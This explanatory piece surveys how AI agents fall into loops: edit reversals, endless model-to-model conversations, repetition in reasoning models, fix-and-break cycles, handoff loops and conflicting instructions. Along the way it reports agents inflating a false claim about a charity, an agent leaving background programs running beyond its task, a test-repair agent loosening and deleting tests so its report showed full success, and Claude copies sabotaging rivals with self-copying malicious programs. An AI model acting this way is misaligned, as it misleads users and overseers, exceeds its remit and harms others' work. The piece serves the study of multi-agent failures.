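The Village's agents did build on each other's text when they could read it. AI Digest's *Holiday* describes four agents taking turns to add a sentence to a story. The story began with four friends and a portal, and grew to more than 160 sentences over two days, becoming steadily more abstract. The agents were still writing when an organiser returned and steered them toward choosing their next goal. A language model wrote the *Holiday* summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes. The storytelling was harmless, but it shows how an exchange can continue when each addition prompts another.

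The same thing can happen to practical work. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the agents planning a scavenger hunt for people. Within five minutes, the plan included buried time capsules around the world, environmental sensors, a zoomable collage and an analytics dashboard. Most of the additions made sense given the earlier ones, since a hunt needs locations, locations need records, and records might need a dashboard. Kozobarich also describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

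A user's assistant might also get stuck with a website's own chatbot. Nobody seems to have documented such a loop, so this example is also hypothetical. An assistant asks to change a delivery address, and the chatbot replies with a menu that has no such option. The assistant rephrases the request and gets the same menu again. Both programs have followed their own rules correctly, but the address hasn't changed.

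In the nearest recorded case, which is quite different, agents in the AI Village had built a tool to check whether people qualified for benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International. The charity sent a polite refusal, which Kozobarich thinks was probably automated. The agents treated the refusal as evidence that the tool was useful and recorded this in memory for use in later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people. The claim grew as the agents reused their own earlier messages, without needing another reply from the charity's system.

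### Reversal, escalation and accumulation

Three patterns recur in these cases. In a reversal, each agent undoes the other's last change, so the page alternates between two versions. In an escalation, each change is larger than the one before, as with the price of the book about flies. In an accumulation, each agent adds text that gives the other a reason to add more. The table illustrates each pattern with two imaginary assistants. In the escalation column, each assistant is told to give its own user's request twice the priority of any other.

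| Step | Agent | Reversal: a date | Escalation: a shared queue | Accumulation: a shared document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Changes "3 May" to "May 3" | Sets its request to priority 2 | Adds a summary |
| 2 | B | Changes it back to "3 May" | Sets its request to priority 4 | Asks a question about the summary |
| 3 | A | Changes it to "May 3" | Raises its request to priority 8 | Adds an answer |
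| 4 | B | Changes it back to "3 May" | Raises its request to priority 16 | Asks about a term in the answer |

Reversals are the easiest to spot in a page's history, because old versions keep reappearing. The agents may not notice them, though. If an update to the page starts a new run with an empty context, the agent sees only a date in the wrong format and corrects it. It would have to read the page's history to find out that it had already made the same correction 40 times.

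Escalations never return to an earlier state, so a search for repeated versions would miss them. But they tend to reach absurd values quickly, so even a generous limit can stop the loop early. In the table's example, the priority passes 1,000 at the tenth step and a billion at the thirtieth. If the Amazon spiral had started at $134.97, a maximum price of $1,000 would have stopped it in the ninth round.

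Accumulations are harder to recognise, because the page never returns to an earlier state and may never contain an obviously wrong value. For example, each question in the table could be a good one. If the agents reread the whole document at every step, the cost also rises as it does in a long conversation. Starting each run with an empty context doesn't avoid this, because everything the agents have added is still in the document.

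## Conversations that neither agent ends

Two agents can get into a loop without sharing a web page if the software delivers each one's reply to the other as a new message. When one agent writes "Thanks, have a great day!", the natural reply is another farewell. A person could leave the message unanswered, but a model writes something every time the software runs it.

The blog post *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes a program of about 300 lines that sends "Hello there" to one Claude model and passes the reply to a second as if a user had written it. The program repeats this exchange until the blogger stops it with a key combination, and nothing either model writes can end the run.

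Models trained as assistants also tend to invite another message. A reader's comment on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows two copies of GPT-4o discussing how to involve the public in AI projects. One ends a long list of steps by offering to explore another topic. The other replies "Certainly!", writes a longer list and makes the same offer.

Software can give an agent a way to stay silent. OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, wakes its agents every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. An agent with nothing to report replies with a set phrase, which OpenClaw discards. Instructions can also limit when an agent replies. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, mentions a bot in the company's workplace chat that is supposed to reply when somebody addresses it or when it has something thoughtful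 or funny to add. This relies on the bot's judgment, so two such bots might still keep replying to each other.

Anthropic has also let Claude end some conversations. This ability is meant for potentially distressing ones, so it is unlikely to apply when two agents keep thanking each other.

### How replies multiply in a group

If N agents share a chat channel and each answers every message it didn't write, a message from a person gets N replies. Each of those gets N − 1 more, one from every agent except its writer, so round g contains N(N − 1)^(g−1) replies.

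| Agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 48 | 1,536 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 80 | 1,280 | 1.3 million |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 65,610 | 3.9 billion |

With two agents the number of replies stays constant, but a third makes it double every round.

Real agents can't write billions of messages, so unanswered ones pile up. If ten agents each need ten seconds per reply, the channel gets one message a second. Each message adds an item to nine agents' queues and removes one from its writer's, so the backlog grows by eight a second. After an hour, the agents have posted 3,600 messages and have nearly 29,000 replies left to write. If the software lets an agent answer all its waiting messages with one reply, ten agents post only ten messages a round, and the backlog stops growing even though the conversation still doesn't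 end.

Agents may also choose which messages to answer. Suppose each of the N agents answers a message from another agent with probability q, independently of the others. An agent's message then gets q(N − 1) replies on average. If that number is below 1, the exchange ends after an average of 1/(1 − q(N − 1)) messages, counting the first. If it is above 1, the exchange can grow without limit.

If each agent replies to another agent's message with probability q = 0.2, five agents write an average of 0.8 replies per message, and an exchange lasts five messages on average. Adding two more agents raises the average to 1.2 replies per message, so an exchange that survives its first few rounds grows by about a fifth each round. A channel can therefore work well for months and then produce runaway exchanges because somebody added two agents that behave exactly like the others. Real agents wouldn't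 reply at a fixed rate. An agent may ignore a question that already has four answers, unless all four mention it by name.

### The looping tests in *Agents of Chaos*

In February 2026, researchers tried to trap agents in a loop. *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week study in which 20 researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine that ran day and night, and could use email, files, a command line and the chat service Discord. Ash and Flux, the two agents in the looping tests, used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and took instructions from a researcher who was not their owner.

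Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It was a false alarm, because a user had been stepping in every few messages and prompting them to write more. The incident gave the researchers the idea of producing a real loop, which they tried to do four times.

First, the researcher asked Ash to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one, checked at increasing intervals for about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped.

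In the second attempt, the researcher tried to trap Ash in a loop by asking it to record the time of its latest check in a file and to monitor the same file, so that every check would change the file. Ash avoided looping itself by writing two small programs that would run forever, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed problems such as wasted resources and the difficulty of stopping the programs later, but it left the two programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

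In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their recent projects. Flux saw its own user ID on its earlier messages and thought a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy's. Ash identified the mistake precisely but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the conversation. Claude Code replied to its own comments on GitHub because of a similar confusion, but Flux recovered without help.

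In the last attempt, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, and gave them how agents coordinate as a starting topic. The agents did so, and went on to design a coordination protocol and write reusable instructions for it. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

Two versions of *Agents of Chaos* give different accounts of how long this exchange lasted and how it ended. The first version reports that it lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and went on until the owner intervened. The later web version says it lasted about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents cancelled their scheduled jobs themselves. The later account is probably right, since it gives a date and links to the raw logs. If so, the case does not show that the agents needed a person to stop them.

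Even the longer conversation would have been cheap, since reading 60,000 tokens with Claude Opus 5.5 costs 24 cents.

The instructions also came close to asking for an endless conversation, since the agents had to answer every message and include a question in every answer. Their continued talking is therefore weak evidence that agents fall into loops on their own. But nobody asked them to start a project, or asked Ash to leave permanent programs behind in the second attempt. These actions are more surprising because the researchers found that agents rarely scheduled jobs unless their owners told them to.

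The researchers caused repetition by accident when they gave an agent a more ordinary instruction, to check its email and respond when appropriate. The instruction did not say when to stop, and the agent kept replying to emails it had already answered. The researchers first had the agent devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails.

In another case, an agent named Ash published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, confronted it on Discord, rejected its attempts to make amends and finally demanded that it leave the server. Ash agreed and announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but it answered again whenever somebody new addressed it.

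Ash had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. The researchers argue that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed without a way to opt out. The episode ended after more than an hour, when Ash's owner told Ash that the server was its own and Ash agreed to stay. People prompted Ash's replies, so this was not a loop between agents. But if a second agent in the channel had answered every message, each announcement that Ash was done would have prompted another reply.

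### Conversations without a task

Researchers have also connected models with no task except to talk. The best-known results come from Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Bowman and Fish discuss how two copies of Claude, after enough turns, fell into a feedback loop of language resembling Buddhism or Eastern mysticism. Anthropic's researchers called this the "spiritual bliss attractor state". In an introduction to another interview with Fish, Rodriguez describes Sanskrit terms, spiritual emojis and pages that were blank except for full stops. Some of these conversations began with the models as adversaries.

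The model sometimes entered the same state even when it had a specific task or role. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of such automated tests, according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in a reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

The bliss state disappeared in Claude models from version 4.5 onward, according to an experiment from the Mythos Preview system card that *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises. Anthropic ran 200 conversations for each of seven models. In each conversation, two copies of a model talked for 30 turns after an instruction such as "You may act freely in this open-ended context". While 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 ended in the bliss state, copies of Opus 4.6 ended up exchanging single emojis in 57% of conversations, and copies of Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66%.

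Copies of Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of their conversations ended in a circular discussion of their inability to end the conversation. They typically started with doubts about their own experience, sometimes wrote a sonnet together, thanked each other and tried to conclude, then discussed why they hadn't. An agent can evidently recognise a loop and describe it accurately but still prolong it, because describing the loop adds another message.

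The researchers fixed these conversations at 30 turns and gave the models no way to leave earlier, so the endings are little evidence of whether a model would leave if it could. A lone emoji or full stop may be the closest a model can get to silence in this setup, but the software delivers it like any other message.

The system card also describes what Mythos Preview does when the other side only ever writes "hi". Here too, the model notices the repetition early but keeps replying. For about seven turns it is confused and comments on the pattern. It then entertains itself with stories, fun facts or newsletters, which become more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, before its replies shrink to emojis or a "hi" of its own.

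According to *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 tend to start building things when they talk to each other. One pair drafted a "Growth Contract" for planning a career. One copy asked for the function, domain and constraint needed to fill it in, and the other asked for the same three facts. Both were acting as assistants, and there was no user to supply the answers.

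Exact repetition seems to be more common in some models than others. A reader of the post estimated it by compressing the transcripts, since repeated text shrinks more. Transcripts from Trinity Large, an openly available model, shrank by a factor of 57, compared with 11 or 12 for GPT-5.2 and about 11 for Opus 4.6. The reader called this a crude heuristic, but the result matched the post's observation that Trinity and the Olmo models repeated themselves word for word much more than the rest.

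Pairing different models doesn't necessarily help. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 that began with consciousness and moved on to "cosmic comedy" in increasingly ornate language. When Ko and Geiping had different models debate, the conversations usually settled into a style between the ones each model reached with a copy of itself.

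Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that the bliss state may come from a slight bias in Claude toward spiritual subjects, too small to notice in one answer, which grows as each reply builds on the last. The price of the book about flies grew in a similar way. The explanation would also account for why different models drift toward different subjects, since each would have its own biases. But it remains a hypothesis, and it better explains why a conversation drifts toward a subject than why it stays there.

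### Why a model continues a repetition

If a model's context contains the same sentence several times, the likeliest continuation is often the same sentence again.

In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in a model about the size of GPT-2 Large. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words, and fed each to the model up to 100 times in a row. After one repetition, the model assigned more than 90% of the words a higher probability than it had the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. This happened even with the random strings, but ordinary sentences reached a high probability sooner. People almost never write this way, and only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text that the researchers examined repeated the one before.

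The researchers supplied the repeated sentences themselves, so the effect doesn't depend on the model having written them. If agent A starts repeating itself, its sentences also fill agent B's context. B then becomes more likely to repeat them, which gives A more copies to read. This would explain why both models kept up a repetition in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*.

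Whether such a loop ends depends on where the probability of repeating the sentence levels off. If it levels off at 0.99, a model that samples its words will write about 100 more copies on average before it stops. A model that always picks the most likely word will repeat the sentence forever. Xu and colleagues trained a model to make each further repetition of a sentence less likely, and its text became less repetitive with no loss of quality.

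A model may also repeat itself when it is uncertain about what to write. The 2026 survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes experiments by Ivgi and colleagues in which models became increasingly uncertain as they wrote. The output went from correct facts to invented ones, then to degraded text, and finally to the same sequence repeated word for word.

### Loops in reasoning models

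Instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, became less prone to such loops. But the problem has returned in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-word sequence at least 20 times.

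With randomness turned off, a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and a version with 32 billion looped in 37%. Harder problems made looping more common. OpenThinker3-1.5B, another small model, looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Most developers advise against running such models with so little randomness because they loop.

OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on reasoning written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. The smaller model looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. A perfect copy would loop no more than the original, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning were a major cause of the looping.

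They used a simple maze to show how this could happen. A path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. At every point in the training examples, the walker moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. Returning to the start is easier to learn than choosing the right branch. A model that can't tell the branches apart divides the 0.7 equally among them, giving each 0.14, so its most likely move at the junction is to return to the start, at 0.3. If it always makes the most likely move, it keeps walking to the junction and returning to the start.

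Suppose the easy move has probability p and the model can't distinguish the right move from n − 1 others. The easy move is the most likely single choice when p > (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, this happens with three or more branches. When the researchers trained a small model on the five-branch maze and turned off randomness, it reached the goal only 5% of the time, although guessing a branch would have worked 20% of the time.

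Adding randomness got the model out of most of these loops but didn't teach it the way through the maze. In a version where the training examples also explored wrong branches, the model took about 67 steps at a standard level of randomness, compared with 25 for a model that had learned perfectly.

A model can also loop when it has learned the choices nearly perfectly. In another version, the walker in the training examples picked a branch at random on each visit to the junction. The model learned to give the five branches almost equal probabilities, but it slightly favoured the same ones from one visit to the next. With randomness turned off, it visited the branch it chose most often almost 12 times on average. When the training examples slightly favoured branches that the walker hadn't yet tried, the model no longer revisited any branch.

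Once a loop starts, it can also strengthen itself. In one of every thousand training examples, the researchers had a walker go back and forth between the start and the junction. This hardly affected the model's first moves, but with every round of a loop, the model's probability of returning to the start rose closer to 1.

For two assistants in a stalled conversation, thanking each other or restating the plan is easier than working out what would finish the task. Pipis and colleagues tested single models, so this is an analogy, but it suggests why an agent might keep sending polite summaries instead of a solution.

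In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) assembled 700 problems meant to cause loops, including calculations to as many as 500 digits, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes, and told the models to show every step. The most affected model, with 7 billion parameters, looped on 62% of them. Even Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, strong models that are now more than a year old, each looped on about 5% with reasoning turned on, mostly by repeating digits. Neither looped on the 2025 AIME problems. The high rates therefore reflect problems and instructions that encourage repetition.

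Loops of repeated sentences were mainly a problem for reasoning models. They often began when a model couldn't find a solution but kept trying. It would start one sentence after another with "But" or "Wait" and rephrase the same ideas before it began repeating whole sentences. Duan and colleagues traced the repetition partly to attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the context influences the next word. The models they examined attended most to the start of the context and the most recent text, so once the recent text was all repetition, little else influenced what came next.

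The two copies of GPT-5.2 were also stuck. Neither had the three facts needed for the contract, so exchanging more messages could not supply them.

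## Handoffs, reviews and retries without a limit

Agents can also get stuck when a developer has built them to work as a team on a clear task. Some repetition is deliberate. A reviewer sends faulty code back to the coder, a program retries a failed step, and an agent passes a request to another that is better suited to it. Each of these can return work to an agent that has already handled it, so the team needs a rule for when to stop. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), many teams of coding agents stop either when the agents agree that the work is done or when they run out of allowed rounds.

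### A fix that undoes the last fix

Suppose a coder agent writes a function that tidies the names people type into a form. A reviewer agent reports the most serious fault it finds in each version. The coder sees the current code and the latest report, but no earlier ones.

| Round | Coder's change | "␣Ana␣" becomes | "Ana Maria" becomes | Reviewer's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves names as typed | "␣Ana␣" | "Ana Maria" | Remove the stray spaces |
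| 2 | Deletes every space | "Ana" | "AnaMaria" | Keep the space between names |
| 3 | Leaves names as typed | "␣Ana␣" | "Ana Maria" | Remove the stray spaces |

Both reports are correct, and each change fixes the fault that the reviewer described. But round 3 brings back the code from round 1, so the cycle can start again. Deleting spaces only at the ends of a name would end the cycle. A good model would find this fix at once in such a small function. In a large program, though, the two requirements may concern different files, and the coder may break the second before learning of it.

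Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, produced cycles like this with one model doing both jobs. They took 40 submissions to each of 20 programming-contest problems and repeatedly asked a model to find and fix bugs, showing it only the current code. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, both small and more than a year old. With randomness turned off, the model frequently ended up adding and removing the same changes forever. Some of these cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one.

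Cycles were longer and more common when the model could fix only one bug at a time than when it rewrote the whole file. The researchers suggest that rewriting the whole file lets a model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a single fix may require another change to compensate for it.

The models also tended to break working programs more often than they repaired broken ones. When Gemini started from correct code and fixed one bug at a time, with some randomness, a step broke a working program 21.6% of the time and repaired a broken one 2.0% of the time. If these rates stayed constant, the share of working programs, w, would settle at about 8% regardless of where it started, because breakages and repairs balance when 0.216w = 0.020(1 − w). But when Gemini started from incorrect programs and rewrote whole files with randomness turned off, a step repaired a broken program 10.1% of the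 time and broke a working one 7.3% of the time.

The researchers also found a pattern in the Qwen model's internal activity that was stronger when the model judged code to be buggy. When they weakened this pattern, the model stopped editing. It left every correct program intact but no longer repaired any incorrect ones.

A fix that breaks something else need not start a cycle. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) examines a model's repeated repairs to code that sets up computer infrastructure, which can cause previously passing checks to fail. Of the breakages that the model eventually corrected, it corrected 80.4% in the next round. This figure excludes breakages that it never corrected.

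An agent can also bring back an old fault by relying on outdated evidence. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) describes a program that was supposed to encode text by shifting each letter 4 places along the alphabet, but shifted it 12. A repair changed the number to 4, and the new version passed its check. In the next revision, the agent used a record from the old version and restored the 12. An agent makes the same mistake when it clicks on a web page that has changed since it last looked. The paper proposes tying each record to the version of the code it describes, and rejecting the record if the code has changed.

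### Work that continues after a correct answer

Two agents can also reach a correct answer and then lose it because neither stops. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) paired a designer agent with a programmer agent and gave them the task "Write a mathematical game of Fibonacci", after the sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The designer's instructions were to suggest designs, and the programmer's were to reply only with code in C. Neither agent's instructions mentioned finishing. The researchers set a high cap of 10,000 turns to see how long the agents would keep talking.

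They tested 12 pairs of agents, using seven open models of various sizes. Four pairs had a correct program in the first turn. Three of these drifted away from it, after 3, 21 and 69 turns, and never returned. The fourth, a pair of DeepSeek-R1 models, kept a correct solution to the end. The other eight pairs never had one. Stopping every run after the first turn would have left four pairs with a correct program instead of one. Drift usually began when the designer brought up a related topic.

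Repetition did not reliably show which pairs had failed. The successful DeepSeek-R1 pair repeated itself for 7,655 turns, while the pair of Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 repeated itself for 9,730 turns and never solved the task. A pair of Llama 3.3 models lost its correct solution without repeating itself.

The study used one loosely worded task, ran each pair only twice, and tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. The task also had no natural end, because a developer can always add another feature to a game. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens when nobody defines "finished" than of how well current agents write programs.

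### Retries that cannot succeed

Agents have a clearer stopping point when their work must pass a test, but they may not be able to reach it. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) studied a team of five agents that tested a prototype of a large business web application. One agent chose the features to test, and three others planned, coded and ran each test. The fifth revised failed tests and sent them back to be rerun.

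Lee analysed 300 consecutive reports that the system produced over 126 days, covering ten groups of tests. Seven groups eventually passed, after an average of 4.4 rounds of repair, but the other three did not.

In the worst case, the planning agent produced plausible tests, but the coding agent's replies contained no code that the software could extract. The system used up its limit of 16 retries on each of 113 reports in a row, making about 1,800 retries without running a single test. The limit applied to each report separately, and nothing stopped the system from starting the next one.

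Some of the tests that passed had stopped checking anything useful. One required a value to equal 5, but in the fourth round of repair the agent changed it to accept almost any value other than zero. In another group, the agent deleted a failing test at the seventh retry, and the final report showed 100% of the remaining tests passing. Lee attributes this to the agents having no reliable record of what each test was supposed to check. A loop can therefore end with a report of success while the fault remains.

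### Requests that no agent accepts

In a transfer cycle, two agents keep handing a request back and forth because each classifies it as the other's job. Suppose a company's billing agent must transfer app faults to technical support, and its support agent must transfer questions about charges to billing. A customer writes, "The app charged me twice." The billing agent classifies this as an app fault and transfers it to support. The support agent classifies it as a question about a charge and transfers it back. The billing agent then applies the same rule to the same message and transfers it again.

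Every transfer follows the instructions and succeeds, so the software has no error to report. The customer just keeps waiting.

A user of the agent-building kit LlamaIndex reports a cycle like this in *The Perils of Infinite Loops in a Multi-Agent System*. The user had one agent for addition and another for multiplication. When the user opened a connection and typed "Multiply the last answer by 2", the system kept transferring the request to an agent that kept asking for another transfer. The user posted no log, and another forum member suggested adding one to find the cause. Possibly, neither agent could do the task because a new connection had no last answer to multiply. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2024 complaint from users of CrewAI, another such kit, that allowing agents to delegate had led to an infinite loop.

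Chatwoot, which makes customer-support software, lists several causes of endless handoffs in the documentation for its own kit. Agents may have conflicting instructions, overlapping conditions for handing off, or no clear guidance on when to handle a request themselves. One of its suggestions is to let specialist agents hand requests back only to a central agent, which decides where to send them. This removes the direct route between billing and support, but a request can still circulate through the central agent if that agent doesn't consider which specialists have already declined it.

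If each agent independently had a 10% chance of accepting a request, the agents would transfer it nine times on average before one accepted it. Real decisions are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that declined a request because of its instructions will probably decline it again, so the cycle could last much longer.

A developer could forbid agents from returning a request to the agent that sent it. This would end a loop between two agents, though it wouldn't make either one able to help. Three agents could still loop without breaking the rule if billing sends the request to support, support sends it to accounts, and accounts sends it back to billing.

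### How often teams repeat themselves

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, measured repetition alongside other failures in agent teams. They collected records of 1,642 runs from seven openly available systems working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts read 150 records closely, without preset categories, and noted what went wrong until they found no new kinds of failure.

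Three annotators then independently labelled small sets of records, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the end, their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. This process produced MAST, a classification of 14 kinds of failure.

OpenAI's o1 model used the classification to label the full collection. Agreement between its labels and those of human experts was 0.77 on the same scale. The model found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked 83% of the failures it labeled.

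Step repetition, where agents unnecessarily redo completed steps, was the most common kind of failure, at 15.7%. Failure to recognise when to stop made up 12.4%, and stopping too early made up 6.2%. The shares for all 14 kinds add up to about 100%, so they are shares of the failures found and don't show what fraction of runs got stuck. A repeated step also doesn't have to be part of an infinite loop.

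Missing information can cause repetition. In one of the records, a phone agent knew the required username format but didn't tell the supervising agent. The supervisor didn't ask, and its logins kept failing.

Most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the others used GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-Coder or CodeLlama. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the shares may not describe current agent teams. The shares also varied between systems, as OpenManus and HyperAgent tended to repeat steps, while AppWorld's agents often stopped too early.

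Later work suggests that agents still had trouble knowing when to stop, while repetition was often harmless. In a follow-up with researchers at IBM, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, including some running on Gemini 3 Flash. They called confusion about when to stop "a critical bottleneck" and classed it as fatal to a run, unlike messy behaviour that could still lead to success.

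*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also applied MAST to newer models and found that step repetition was the most common failure in all of them. But with Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared more often in successful runs (71%) than in failed ones (59%). Some of this repetition may be part of exploring a problem.

Agents can loop without sharing a process. Wikipedia's FrescoBot and Mathbot ran separately and still redid the same edits 41 times. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition, as MAST defines it, depends on a shared process and doesn't arise when each agent has its own context. This may be true of loops that fit MAST's definition.

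### Finding unlimited loops in source code

Cemri and colleagues studied what agents had done. Hou and colleagues instead looked for places in source code where a loop could run without a limit. Their checker, IAL-SCAN, works on projects written in the programming language Python with any of eight agent-building kits. It follows five steps:

1. It lists the relevant parts of the code, including loops, calls to models and tools, stored text that can grow, exits and limits. It also covers connections that a developer makes through a kit's settings, such as a rule in the kit LangGraph that sends tool results back to the model.
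2. It draws a map of these parts, with an arrow wherever one can lead to another.
3. It looks for routes that return to where they started. It keeps those that the program can actually enter and that repeatedly call models or tools, or keep adding to stored text.
4. It works out what decides whether each route continues and looks for a limit that covers the whole route. An exit doesn't count as a limit if it depends on the model's output. If a coder may take 20 turns per attempt but a reviewer may demand any number of attempts, the route through the reviewer is still unlimited.
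5. It uses a language model, GPT-5.5, to remove likely false alarms.

One of the confirmed faults is in the planning code of a project called LiteRAG. The following is a simplified reconstruction:

```
success = False
while not success:
    while not success:
        reply = ask_model(request)
        try:
            plan = read_plan(reply)
            success = True
        except ParserError:
            pass
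    if not acceptable(plan):
        success = False
```

The inner loop requests a plan from the model. If the program can't read the reply, it ignores the error and tries again. Once it can read the reply, it checks whether the plan is acceptable. If not, it sets `success` back to `False`, which makes it send the same request again.

If most replies are readable and acceptable, the code finishes after one or two attempts, and a developer testing it would see nothing wrong. But the code doesn't count the attempts, so if a user asks for something that no acceptable plan can achieve, it keeps calling the model, and each reply costs money. IAL-SCAN reports the fault because an unreadable reply and a rejected plan both lead back to the model call, with no limit on either path.

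A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA had another fault. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on the number of retries. Each failure makes the next request longer.

The checker first found 340 possible faults in the 6,549 projects. GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed those independently, then settled their disagreements and confirmed 68. In the other six, the checker had missed a limit, such as a kit's default of three rounds.

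| What can repeat without a limit | Confirmed faults | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 | 13 |
| Steps in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the program | 7 | 2 |
| Restarted runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The total includes many faults that need only one agent, so it is not a count of loops between agents. The researchers examined code rather than runs, so the total also doesn't show how many runaway runs occurred.

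The count doesn't show how common such faults are, partly because nobody knows how many the checker missed. The researchers found the seven known misses by reviewing places that only a coding agent or a directly prompted model had flagged. But the coding agent had caught only 50 of the 68 confirmed faults and the prompted model only 23, so all three methods may have missed others. When the researchers repeated the analysis twice on the projects with possible faults, the filtering step kept 64 and then 60 of the 68.

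The checker doesn't evaluate the meaning of the agents' work, so it would pass the coder and reviewer in the first example if they had a limit of 50 rounds, even though they could use all 50 to delete and restore the same spaces.

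## Agents with incompatible instructions

The coder and reviewer that kept deleting and restoring spaces could have stopped, because one version of the code would have satisfied both reports. Sometimes no result would satisfy both agents' instructions. Suppose two colleagues, Priya and Tom, share a calendar, and each has an assistant that manages it. Priya has asked hers to keep the weekly meeting on Tuesday, and Tom has asked his to keep it on Thursday. Priya's assistant moves the meeting to Tuesday, and Tom's moves it back. Both assistants read the calendar correctly and do as their users asked, but the meeting keeps moving.

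Two instructions are incompatible if no state of the shared system satisfies both. At least one agent therefore always sees a fault. If it repairs that fault, it creates one for the other agent, so the system never settles.

A better model wouldn't help, because no edit to the calendar entry would satisfy both agents' instructions. The loop can end only if something else changes, such as an agent losing its access or no longer trying, a person changing an instruction, or the colleagues holding two separate meetings.

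Faster agents don't help either. Suppose n agents each want a different version of a program on one server. An agent needs its version to stay in place for v minutes while it runs tests, and each rival replaces that version at random, once every t minutes on average. The chance that the version survives the tests is

e^(−(n − 1)v/t).

If v and t are both 10 minutes, the chance is 37% with two agents, 14% with three and 2% with five. If every agent becomes twice as fast, v and t both halve, so the chances stay the same, but the agents get through twice as many rounds in an hour.

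An agent whose version is still in place may report success and end its run. The others then replace that version, and the report its user received is no longer true. All three agents could finish this way, with only the last report still correct.

Agents can also overwrite each other when they have the same goal. Anthropic had a group of agents try to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. The files' history might look much like that of Priya and Tom's calendar. But one working version would have met every agent's goal, so better coordination could solve the problem.

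### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents received incompatible instructions. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked from separate virtual machines (simulated computers). A fourth machine held a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server and handles requests. One copy had to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. These instructions were incompatible because only one version could serve as the backend, even though all three could exist as files.

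At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers carried out 120 runs per model.

Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other's work while protecting their own, and they became more aggressive as the conflict went on, eventually writing malicious programs that copied themselves. Like the harmless programs that Ash left running in *Agents of Chaos*, some of these ran in a loop outside the model, so they could keep attacking a rival's work without any further decision by the model.

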